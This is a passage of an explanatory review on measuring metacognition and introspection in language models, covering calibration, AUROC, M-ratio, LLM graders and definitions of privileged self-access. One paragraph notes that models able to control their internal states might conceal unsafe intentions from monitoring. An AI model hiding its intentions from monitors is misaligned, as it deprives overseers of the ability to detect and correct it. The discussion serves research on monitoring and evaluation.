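# Stronger models as reference standards for testing metacognition in weaker models

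## Metacognition in language models and the three jobs of a reference model

Metacognition is monitoring one's own thinking and using what one notices to control it. A student who notices that she hasn't understood a chapter is monitoring her thinking, and she exercises control when she goes back to reread it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often produce text that resembles monitoring. They attach phrases like "I'm fairly sure" to their answers and give a percentage for their confidence when asked. People who rely on the answers want to know whether those phrases and percentages reflect how likely the answers are to be correct.

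To test a language model's metacognition, researchers often use a second model, usually a stronger one. The model being tested is the *tested model*, and the second is the *reference model*. The reference model may mark the tested model's answers, interpret what the tested model reports about itself, or compete with it at predicting the tested model's behaviour. The *reference standard* is whatever researchers treat as the truth or the basis for comparison in a test. The term comes from medicine, where doctors judge a new diagnostic test against the best existing one.

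### Monitoring, control and a missing definition

Psychologists used the term "metacognition" long before language models existed. Flavell's early definition, quoted in *The case for metacognitive reflection*, covers any knowledge or mental activity that is about thinking or regulates it. In 1990, Nelson and Narens distinguished an object level, which does the task, from a meta-level, which oversees it. Monitoring carries information about accuracy up to the meta-level, and control sends adjustments back down.

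The two can diverge, and *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tests for this in language models. On most of its 524 items, each of 20 models first answered a question and then chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer. Five models kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew over 90% of its answers, although almost all of them were correct. Eight models withdrew wrong answers clearly more often than right ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average gap, at 39 percentage points.

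Selective behaviour is evidence of monitoring, but a lack of it is much harder to interpret. Cacioli reads the keep-everything pattern as monitoring without control, which may be right, but a model that monitored nothing would leave the same record. In another task, models could ask for a hint before answering. Sonnet answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli takes as a failure to regulate. But a hint halved the credit for a correct answer, so a model with a better than even chance of being right would lose expected credit by asking for one.

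*Metacognition in LLMs*, a July 2026 survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues, found no clear or agreed definition of metacognition in language models. Some of the work it covers uses the term for a model's ability to judge its competence from its internal representations. Other work uses it for a model's belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true, or for maintaining performance by switching strategy when a task changes. Often it just means that a model reviews and revises its output, which is only loosely what psychologists mean by the term. The survey includes all of these uses, but someone designing a test has to pick one. Most tests of monitoring use something fairly narrow: a *self-assessment*, meaning any statement or choice by which a model conveys how well it did, will do or would behave, plus a record of what actually happened.

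### What a model can report about itself

The most common self-assessment is confidence in an answer already given. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, distinguish two ways to measure it. An evaluator can ask the model for its confidence, in words or as a percentage, or, with access to the model's output probabilities, can check how much probability the model put on its answer. Studies they review consistently find that these probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than the stated figures do. Stated figures are also mostly too high, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and they are coarse. In one experiment that Liu and colleagues describe, over 75% of the responses on a 0–100 scale fell on three values.

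It may be better to ask models about something other than confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their own work on 38 tasks for effort, ability, understanding and several other qualities. Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence ratings did.

A model can also predict its success before it answers. It then has no written answer to inspect for flaws, so its prediction has to draw on whether it knows the answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, tested this on 10 fairly small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. When asked directly, the models gave estimates almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. The researchers then trained each model to predict its own accuracy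 and read the prediction from its internal activations, and the correlation rose to 0.73.

That number overstates what the models had learned. Their predictions tracked accuracy on questions close to the training material, but on more distant topics they tracked consistency, meaning how heavily the model favoured one option over the rest. Consistency is a decent stand-in for knowledge except when a model reliably picks the same wrong option. In those cases, the trained models wrongly predicted success.

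A model can also be tested on how well it predicts its own behaviour, rather than whether its answers are correct. An evaluator can ask a model how it would respond to a prompt, then run that prompt in a fresh session and compare the response with the prediction. Steyvers and Peters cite experiments from 2024 by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour better than they predicted another model's. Some researchers take this as a sign of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outsider could not get as reliably with the same resources.

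Finally, a model can explain a choice, for instance by stating how much weight it gave to price and to location in recommending a flat. The evaluator can check the explanation by varying price and location and seeing how much the recommendations change. Liu and colleagues report a study by Cash and Oppenheimer in which GPT-5 described its decision processes about as well as people describe theirs, which the older GPT-4o could not do.

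### Scoring a self-assessment

Suppose a small model answers 1,000 open-ended factual questions and gets 600 right. After each answer it reports either that it is confident or that it is unsure, with these results:

| | Confident | Unsure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Wrong | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) starts from a table of the same form and points out that every measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is calculated from such a table. The confidence reports in this example are useful, because a user who accepts only the confident answers gets 80% accuracy (480 of 600) instead of 60%. However, that user also discards 120 correct answers along with 280 wrong ones.

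One thing to measure is *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80%. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × |average confidence − share correct|

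If "confident" in the example stood for 90% and "unsure" for 50%, the gaps would be 10 and 20 points, and the ECE would be 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14. Relabeling the two reports as 80% and 30% would reduce the ECE to zero, but the model would be no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that attached 60% to all 1,000 answers would also have an ECE of zero, and its reports would be useless for deciding which answers to check. Cacioli (2026) makes the same point in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* with an imaginary model that reports 90% on every question and is right 90% of the time.

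AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures something that calibration misses. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

AUROC = P(the correct answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(tie)

An AUROC of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. In the example, 80% of the correct answers are confident (480 of 600) and 70% of the wrong ones are unsure (280 of 400), so the correct answer has the higher confidence in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs. Both answers are confident in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of pairs and both are unsure in 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%, so 38% of pairs are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75.

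That score is realistic. Steyvers and Peters report 0.778 for GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions. If we treat keeping and withdrawing an answer as two levels of confidence, Sonnet's 39-point gap in Cacioli's battery gives an AUROC of about 0.70.

AUROC also has a weakness, because it depends on how well the model does the task. Suppose a model knows the answers to 200 of 1,000 two-choice questions and guesses at random on the other 800. It gets 600 right, like the model in the example, but 400 of those are luck, and nothing in the model distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Even if it monitors itself perfectly, and so is confident on exactly the 200 it knows, its AUROC is only 0.67. A low score can therefore reflect ignorance of the subject rather than poor monitoring. *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that calibration scores have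 the same problem and can make the same model look good at metacognition on an easy task and bad at it on a hard one.

Psychologists have a measure designed to separate knowing from knowing that one knows. It comes from signal detection theory, which treats each two-choice decision as a reading of noisy internal evidence. Call the two possible answers A and B. The ability to tell them apart is d′ ("d-prime"):

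d′ = z(share of B items answered B) − z(share of A items answered B)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. The companion quantity, meta-d′, comes from the confidence ratings. It is the d′ that an ideal observer, one who wasted no evidence when rating confidence, would need in order to produce the ratings that the evaluator saw. Dividing one by the other gives the M-ratio:

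M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

A value of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the evidence that went into the answers. Under Fleming and Lau's interpretation, a value of 0.7 means that the ratings do not use 30% of that evidence. A value above 1 suggests that the ratings use information that the answers did not.

Correcting for d′ can change which model scores higher on metacognition. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave three models three two-choice tasks and found M-ratios between about 0.65 and 0.90. AUROC largely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a higher AUROC but a lower M-ratio when judging the sentiment of sentences than Mistral-Medium did when judging whether sentences came from speech or writing. The M-ratio has critics too, but Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods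 for measuring metacognition*, compared it with other measures and found none that was clearly better.

The M-ratio formula requires a two-way choice, which open-ended questions don't offer. Cacioli shows that applying it to them anyway gives an M-ratio near 1, regardless of the quality of the monitoring. AUROC is therefore the sensible score for the 1,000 questions in the example, and 0.75 is the true value for measuring any later distortion. But a second model with a different accuracy might score above or below 0.75 for reasons that have little to do with self-knowledge.

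### Grader, rater, outside predictor

The table assumed that somebody knew which answers were correct and that the model's reports were already sorted into confident and unsure. Neither is guaranteed for open-ended answers, because the same fact can be worded in many ways and hedges vary in strength. Grading and sorting the answers by hand takes time and money, so evaluators increasingly use another language model to do it.

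*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the name *LLM-as-a-judge* to the practice of using a large language model (LLM) to judge answers, and described three versions of it. The judge picks the better of two answers, scores a single answer, or marks an answer using a reference solution. On open-ended chat questions, the strongest judge tested, GPT-4, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. A judge can return a score, a ranking, a label or a written assessment, and an evaluator can use one judge or a jury of several (*Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, 2025).

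In a test of metacognition, a judge can do either of two different jobs. A *grader* marks the tested model's answers right or wrong. In the example, it fills in the rows of the table by deciding that 600 answers are correct and 400 are wrong. Recent models do this well when they have the solution. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) reports that ten of them marked 600 answers to very hard questions with 96.5% accuracy on average, though near-unanimous votes among the judges determined what counted as correct for most items. Marking errors carry over into the measure of metacognition, and Cacioli had to withdraw a finding about accuracy and confidence after discovering that a text-matching scorer had missed many correct answers.

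A *rater* judges the tested model's self-assessment. If the model had written "probably Lisbon, though I may be mixing up two treaties" instead of choosing between two labels, the rater would have to decide whether that counts as confident or unsure, which determines the column the answer goes in. Raters also score longer material, such as the explanation of a choice. A lenient rater and a strict one could produce different tables, and therefore different AUROCs, from the same 1,000 replies.

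Grader and rater have this in common, that the evaluator takes their word. Their verdicts are the reference standard. An *outside predictor* has no such authority. It sees the question, and perhaps some record of how the tested model behaved before, and it tries to predict what the tested model will do or whether it will get the answer right. A language model can do this, and so can a much simpler statistical classifier. The tested model makes its own prediction, and the evaluator compares the two. The truth is then the tested model's own behaviour, which neither contestant gets to decide. (If the prediction concerns correctness, somebody must still mark the answers, so a study may need a grader as well as a predictor.)

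In the example, an outside predictor would guess which of the same 1,000 questions the small model gets right. The table's rows would stay the same, and the outsider's guesses would form a second set of columns with their own AUROC. If that AUROC were also 0.75, the small model's reports would still help a user decide which answers to trust, but they would no longer be evidence that the model knows anything about itself that an outsider could not work out from the questions.

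## Defining self-knowledge by comparison with an outside model

The small model from the example no longer counts as having self-knowledge once an outside predictor also reaches an AUROC of 0.75. This assumes that self-knowledge means knowing something about yourself better than others can. Alston (1971), in *Varieties of Privileged Access*, describes a very common, though contested, view among philosophers that people know their own thoughts and feelings better than anyone else can. Alston collected passages from Descartes, Locke, Hume and later writers, many of whom held that such knowledge cannot be mistaken or that nobody could have grounds for doubting it. Most of the passages don't mention other people, but Alston still reads them as making a comparison, because none of these writers would have said that others have the same access to a person's thoughts and feelings.

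*The Value of Privileged Access* argues that self-knowledge requires a person to be better placed than everyone else to know something, and to owe that advantage to a method nobody else could use. It supports the second requirement with the case of someone alone in an apartment, who may know better than anybody that a spider is crossing the wall, though nobody would call that self-knowledge. Byrne, in *Introspection and Evidence*, calls access by such a method "peculiar" and gives the example of an itch. You feel your own itch, but you learn about someone else's from their behaviour, a recent insect bite or what they tell you.

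Psychologists turned the comparison into a method. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes one of their cases, in which shoppers who had chosen a pair of stockings seemed unaware that its position had influenced them, and denied it when someone suggested it. In such studies, people's explanations of their own behaviour closely matched outside observers' guesses. Nisbett and colleagues inferred that both groups relied on the same everyday theories about why people do things. In tests of language models, a second model now often serves as the outside observer.

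### From accurate reports to an advantage over outsiders

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) defines introspection without comparing the model to an outsider. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The definition deliberately omits privileged access. Many philosophers and psychologists doubt that even people have much of it, and think we read our own minds with the same "theory of mind" that we use on others.

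Requiring a causal link already excludes many self-reports. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process, it reported having read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. They think the whole description is most likely an imitation of how human writers talk about their work. If so, even the parts that happened to be accurate would not count as self-knowledge.

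Comșa and Shanahan's positive example is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The user sets it, and the model cannot read it directly. But a high temperature tends to produce odder text, so the model can infer the setting from what it has written. They accept a correct inference of this kind as a minimal case of introspection, because a causal chain runs from the temperature through the text to the model's report.

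Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, had earlier proposed a stricter definition, in which introspection gives a model access to facts about itself that nobody could derive from its training data alone. A tested model knows a fact by introspection if it meets two conditions:

1. It reports the fact correctly when asked.
2. A stronger language model that has the tested model's training data, and gets the same question, does not report the fact.

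The outside model has to be stronger so that the tested model cannot outperform it simply by reasoning better from the same evidence. Binder and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a few statements. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" fails them because many models would give the same answer. "I am GPT-4o" probably fails too, since the name is likely to appear in the model's prompt or training data. Whether "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" passes depends on the training data. If the data contained many corrections of the model's multiplication, another model could draw the same conclusion from them, but if it contained none, the statement could be introspective.

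Sampling temperature exposes a gap in this definition. The user chooses the temperature after training, so a model cannot learn it from the training data, and an outside model that gets only the question never sees the text the tested model wrote. The tested model could therefore meet the definition by rereading its own output and guessing its temperature from the odd sentences.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that such a model is not introspecting. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature, shows them the thermometer when they wake up and asks whether they have a fever. The person answers correctly, and a causal chain connects their temperature to the answer. This satisfies Comșa and Shanahan's definition, but anyone else could have learned the answer the same way, by reading the thermometer.

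Song and colleagues instead define introspection as a process that gives information about a model's internal states more reliably than any process a third party without special knowledge of the situation could run with the same amount of computation or less. Inferring the temperature from generated text fails this test, because a third party can prompt the model and read the text with no more computation. In Song and colleagues' own experiment, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did. A model that could read its temperature from some internal configuration would pass, provided that an outsider could access that configuration only through computationally intensive probing.

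The definition does not require the process to be perfectly reliable. Computational cost means the amount of computation, not its price, so a model does not gain or lose privileged access because one side runs on less efficient hardware. If a model had a shortcut to the value of a single neuron, most people would not call that introspection, so the definition may need to exclude such low-level states.

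Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, finds this definition more compelling than its two predecessors, which are both too weak in Lindsey's view because a model can meet them by reading its own output. Lindsey would also reserve "introspection" for access to internal states, and use "self-modelling" or "self-knowledge" for knowledge of facts of the form "if someone asked me X, I would answer Y", the kind Binder and colleagues tested.

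Other researchers limit what the outsider can see. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) start with the example of hunger, which you can feel but others must infer from your face, your words or a measurement. They define a model as having *strict* privileged access to a quantity if its internal states encode the quantity and the model can access it, but an observer who knows only the model's input and output text cannot reliably recover it. To create such a quantity, they had models repeat one fixed sentence while trying to raise a score computed from their internal activations, so the visible text contained no information about what the score rewarded.

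| Definition | Who must do worse than the model | What the outsider has |
|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Nobody | – |
| Binder and colleagues | A stronger language model | The tested model's training data and the same question |
| Song and colleagues | Any process available to a third party | Equal or less computation, no special knowledge |
| Aoki and colleagues | An external observer | The model's input and output text |

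### How the verdict depends on the outsider

All of these definitions except Comșa and Shanahan's are relative. They compare the tested model with an outside model, so whether the tested model counts as having self-knowledge can change when only the outside model changes.

Suppose a model correctly predicts its own behaviour on 48% of 1,000 questions, while an outside model shown examples of that behaviour predicts it correctly on 32%. The evaluator concludes from the 16-point lead that the tested model has privileged access. Then a better outside model scores 50%. The tested model's weights and predictions haven't changed, but it no longer has a lead, so the evaluator reaches the opposite conclusion. The two-point gap could easily be noise, but the claim of privileged access would still fail because it requires a clear lead.

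How to interpret the flip depends on the definition. Binder and colleagues require a stronger model to fail but do not specify how much stronger it must be. If one such failure is enough, an evaluator can get a positive verdict by choosing a mediocre comparison model. If every stronger model has to fail, no experiment can settle the question, because someone may always build another stronger model.

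Under Song and colleagues' proposed definition, the 50% outsider matters only if it needs no more computation than the tested model. If it needed ten times as much, the original verdict would stand. If it needed the same amount, the original verdict was arguably wrong from the start, because the definition covers every process available to a third party, including those the evaluator didn't try. An outsider that does as well as the tested model with no more computation therefore refutes the claim of privileged access, while outsiders that do worse only make the claim more plausible.

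Averages can also mislead, because the 480 questions that the tested model gets right need not be among the 500 that the better outsider gets right. If the two sets overlapped only as much as expected by chance, the tested model would be right on 240 questions where the outsider was wrong. Binder and colleagues define introspection fact by fact, so some of those 240 predictions might qualify even though the tested model is less accurate overall. Others would be lucky guesses, and the totals don't distinguish between the two.

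The outside model's access to information matters as much as its skill. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which condo or refrigerator to pick. They randomly set how much each person cared about five attributes, and showed the model only example choices, never these weights. When they later asked GPT-4o how heavily it weighted each attribute, its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights actually driving its choices.

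An observer who sees only that one conversation cannot guess random weights. But an observer who can ask the model for more choices can estimate the weights statistically, which is how the experimenters measured them. So the model has privileged access relative to the first observer but not the second. Singh and colleagues think Song's definition allows the observer to sample choices in this way, but it may not, because collecting many choices takes far more computation than asking for one report.

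Predictions of behaviour raise a similar problem. Giving a model a prompt is usually the most efficient way to find out how it would answer. This takes about as much computation as asking the model to predict its answer, and it is more reliable. Taken literally, the definition based on computation would therefore exclude almost all self-prediction. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite the self-prediction results of Binder and colleagues as evidence of privileged self-access, so they presumably have a more restricted outsider in mind for that case. An evaluator has to specify how capable the outsider is, what it has seen, whether it can query the tested model and how much computation it can use.

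### Information that an observer can use

Information theory can describe this dependence precisely. In Claude Shannon's standard theory, the information that one thing carries about another is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty for an ideal observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* that encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent therefore carry a lot of Shannon information about the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, even though they are useless to someone who cannot break the code.

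A model would also have no privileged access relative to Shannon's ideal observer, who can extract all the information a prompt carries. At temperature zero, a model should give the same answer every time it gets the same prompt, so the prompt carries complete Shannon information about the answer. The model therefore couldn't know its own behaviour better than this observer does. The idea that a model knows itself better than outsiders do makes sense only if the outsiders have limits.

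Xu and colleagues build those limits into the definition. Let V be the set of prediction rules that an observer is able to use. A rule assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, and its surprise at an outcome is −log₂ of the probability it gave to that outcome, measured in bits. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise that any rule in V can achieve when predicting Y without further evidence, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can achieve after seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

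I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Suppose a model prefers the short-term option on half of a set of prompts and the long-term option on the other half. X is the prompt and Y is the model's choice. An observer who hasn't seen the prompt can do no better than give each option 50%, so the average surprise is 1 bit per choice. If a weak observer sees the prompt, and its best rule always gives 60% to the option it considers more likely and is right 60% of the time, the average surprise falls to 0.97 bits. The prompt therefore contains 0.03 bits of usable information for this observer. For a stronger observer whose best rule gives 90% and is right 90% of the time, it contains 0.53 bits. For the ideal observer, it contains the full 1 bit, which is Shannon's value. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls the quantity "observer-relative" because it depends on the observer even when the prompts and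 choices are the same.

Usable information can also increase through processing, which bears on self-knowledge. In Shannon's theory, processing a message can never add to the information it carries about something else. But decrypting a message adds usable information for a reader who could not have decrypted it. Xu and colleagues see the same effect in neural networks, which turn raw input into progressively more informative features.

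A model that has already processed a prompt may have usable information in its activations about the answer it is going to give, while an equally capable outside model has only the prompt. This would give the first model an advantage in predicting its own answer without requiring any special faculty for introspection. The advantage would shrink as outside models improve or gain access to the activations.

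### Should a capacity depend on who is watching?

If self-knowledge is defined by comparison with an outside model, a model could lose it just because another company releases a stronger one. That seems odd, since a person who can tell a ripe melon by its smell keeps that ability when a neighbour gets better at it. If self-knowledge is a fact about the model, this definition seems to describe something else.

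One reply is that the comparison with an outside model is evidence for self-knowledge, not part of its definition. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) defines privileged access as part of a model's computation being inaccessible to an external model. It suggests testing for this with a contest in which researchers would train a different model to predict the responses of the model under study. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) similarly defines privileged access as information about its internal state that a model has and an outside observer lacks. It describes comparing two models trained on identical data about one of them as a standard test. Binder and colleagues also call their results "evidence for introspection", even though their definition itself refers to an outsider.

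The outsider serves as a control, like the untreated group in a drug trial. In the numerical example, its 32% shows how well a predictor can do with general ability and examples of the tested model's behaviour, so the tested model's 16-point lead needs some other explanation. If a better outsider scores 50%, the tested model no longer has a lead to serve as evidence of self-knowledge, but it may still have self-knowledge. It could be reaching its predictions by an internal route while the outsider reaches equally good ones from public evidence. Similarly, someone who knows that you skipped breakfast and lunch may be as sure as you are that you are hungry, though you can also feel it. In Byrne's terms, the model would have peculiar access without privileged access.

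This is a reasonable reply, but it needs a definition of the capacity that leaves outsiders out altogether, and such a definition is hard to write. Lindsey comes closest, with four criteria for a model's description of its own internal state:

- *Accuracy*: the description is correct.
- *Grounding*: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have produced a different description.
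- *Internality*: the causal influence does not pass through text the model has already produced.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model has internally registered the fact about its state before stating it, and is not just putting an impulse into words.

None of these criteria mentions an outside model. But Lindsey explains that a description fails the internality criterion if it can be inferred from the model's earlier outputs, and that depends on the reader. A strong reader might notice a subtle clue in the text that a weak one would miss. Lindsey avoids much of this difficulty by intervening directly on the activations, because the experimenter then knows where the cause lies.

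The other reply accepts that self-knowledge is relative and argues that a relative definition is the useful one. Song and colleagues point out that introspection matters in applications because it would let people bypass external evaluators. If an outside model using the same amount of compute can provide as much information about the tested model as the tested model can, there is no practical reason to ask the tested model. In the example, adding the outsider that scores 50% makes the tested model's 48% less useful, even though the tested model is unchanged.

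*The Value of Privileged Access* makes a related argument about people. A defence lawyer who believes that her client is guilty can usually keep this from him, because he cannot know her mind as securely as she does. This control over what others know is part of why privileged access is valuable. She would lose that control if he found another way to know what she believes, even though nothing in her mind would have changed. The paper also argues that privileged access is probably valuable in itself. Similarly, models able to control their internal states might conceal unsafe intentions from monitoring, as Aoki and colleagues note. The danger depends on how good the monitors are.

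The practical reply seems the better basis for designing tests, because an experiment can show that the tested model did better than particular outsiders with stated resources. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, also frames the hypothesis as a "comparative advantage" in interpreting one's own behaviour. After reviewing results on both sides, it concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

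### When an advantage is not enough

Even if a model outperforms every outside model on questions about itself, it might not be introspecting. Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient for introspection in a strong sense. In their view, a self-report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone cannot explain, and it must also come from a *second-order* representation, meaning an internal state about another internal state. They found that some published tests do not meet the first requirement, because simple classifiers that see only the input do as well as the models.

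Their reason for the second condition is that everything a language model does involves its internal states. A model that labels a film review as positive is using its internal representation of the review's sentiment, and nobody thinks it is introspecting. Defining a label in terms of activations doesn't make the task introspective, and neither does an advantage over another model, because a model already works in its own internal representations, whereas an outside model has to learn to translate them.

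A model can have an advantage over outsiders in predicting its own behavior without representing its own thinking. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model asked whether its answer to some prompt would be even or odd might internally compute the answer and then check whether it is even. This would give it an advantage over outsiders that cannot run the same computation, but it would only require working out a number and then a property of that number.

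Singh and colleagues also imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of an activation exceeds some threshold. The rule might detect tampering very reliably, and an observer who saw only the text could not match its accuracy, but printing a fixed sentence when a threshold is crossed would not amount to self-knowledge.

An experiment by Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, raises this possibility with real models. The technique, concept injection, adds a pattern that represents a concept to a model's activations. To get the pattern for capital letters, Lindsey recorded the activations from a prompt in capitals and subtracted the activations from a control prompt. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its mind and asked whether it noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named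 the concept about 20% of the time. The visible prompt is the same with or without an injection, so someone who sees only the prompt cannot tell the trials apart. Singh and colleagues accept that the experiment meets the condition of privileged access by design.

They doubt that it shows awareness of tampering. Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. To separate these two claims, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. This pushed the model towards the concept without tampering with its activations. A model that detects tampering should treat these trials differently from injections, whereas one that only detects something odd may confuse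 the two.

Models confused prompt manipulation with injected thoughts. When the only options were an injected thought or no injection, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms on normal trials and a fair number of correct detections. But they also labelled gaslight trials as injections. Singh and colleagues then added prompt manipulation as a third option and told the models to distinguish it from an injection. Llama performed near chance and chose the injection option disproportionately often, while Qwen mostly reported no intervention. Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced Lindsey's pattern with two options but also failed with three.

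This is good evidence that the original design cannot distinguish awareness of tampering from a general sensitivity to oddness, which Lindsey had also listed as a possible mechanism. It is weaker evidence about Claude, because Singh and colleagues could not run their test on the version that Lindsey used, and they found that results varied with the wording of the prompt. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude could copy out a sentence while naming an unrelated concept injected over the same words, so it can keep an injected concept apart from the text it reads. But unlike the gaslight prompts, that text did not push the model towards the concept.

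A model would not meet the second-order condition just by passing the three-option test. It might have learned separate cues for odd prompts and altered activations, without representing either as a fact about its own processing. Conversely, a model could represent the contents of its internal states without representing how they arose. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct test of the second-order condition, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

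They do suggest what stronger evidence would look like. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and other parts of the model should use it, for instance to hedge an answer. It should also be distinguishable from the cue that triggers it. If a large activation triggers the report of tampering, researchers could enlarge the activation without tampering, or tamper without enlarging it, and see whether the report tracks the tampering or the size of the activation. These checks would use the tested model's internals, and their results, unlike those of a comparison with an outside model, would not change when a better outside model appeared.

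## Choosing the reference model

A reference model may have to grade answers, rate self-assessments or predict behaviour. These tasks take different abilities, and a high place in general public rankings doesn't guarantee that a model has any of them.

### Strength on the questions in the test

A grader can make two kinds of mistake, so it needs two scores. *Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers it marks correct, and *specificity* is the share of wrong answers it marks wrong. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured both on a task with many acceptable answers. Fourteen language models gave feedback on the mistakes in 366 Python programs written by high-school students. The same models then labelled each other's feedback, and their own, as valid or invalid. For six of the models, the researchers could compare these labels with those of human experts.

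Most graders accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. AICET, the National University of Singapore group that ran the study, gives these figures for all 14 models in its summary, *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*. However, the paper reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other model, and accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, less than any other model.

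Elo ratings did not predict which models would catch errors. Elo, a rating system from chess, rates chatbots by which other models they beat when users vote between two replies. A model can win these votes by writing good replies and still be poor at noticing errors in others' replies.

Overall accuracy is also a bad guide, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. The table below shows how accuracy changes if the same error rates apply to the small model's 1,000 answers, 40% of which are wrong.

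| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy if 7.5% are wrong | Accuracy if 40% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 92.5% | 60.0% |
| At the limits reported for most models | 96% | 25% | 90.7% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 81.5% | 71.7% |

On the feedback data, the best of these three graders is the one that never reads anything. On the 1,000 answers the order reverses. The share of answers that a grader marks correct is

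share marked correct = share truly correct × sensitivity + share wrong × (1 − specificity)

For the middle grader this gives 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.876, so an evaluator would conclude that the small model got 876 answers right when it got 600. Error rates for feedback on code may not carry over to factual questions, and Jain and colleagues don't settle whether they do. But a test of metacognition needs reliable marks on wrong answers, because AUROC depends on them as much as on correct ones.

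Rankings also change with the subject. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had experts mark six models' answers to two sets of questions. GPT-4o got 68% of the 160 business and finance questions right, and Llama 3.3 70B got 46%. On the 40 maths and reasoning questions, Llama got 85% and GPT-4o got 75%. The second gap is only four questions, but it gives reason to doubt that any one model is strongest on every test.

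The safest way to choose a grader is therefore to mark some of the tested model's answers by hand and compare each candidate's grades with those marks. A random sample of 100 of the small model's answers would include about 40 wrong ones, enough for a rough estimate of specificity. A sample of the same size from the Singapore data would include only seven or eight, which is too few.

The evaluator should check a rater differently, by comparing its ratings with those of human readers. The rater has to interpret "probably Lisbon, though I may be mixing up two treaties" as the people who will rely on the answer would, which doesn't require any knowledge of treaties.

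### Whether a grader must know the answer

Krumdick and colleagues also tested whether a model can grade answers to a question that it cannot answer itself. They used 200 questions. Financial professionals wrote 160 business questions and worked solutions from scratch, spending about an hour on each question, and the other 40 questions came from MT-Bench, an existing set of chat questions. Six models answered every question, and experts judged each of the 1,200 answers three times. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers without a clear verdict. Five of the models then each graded the remaining answers with no solution, with its own solution, and with a human-written solution.

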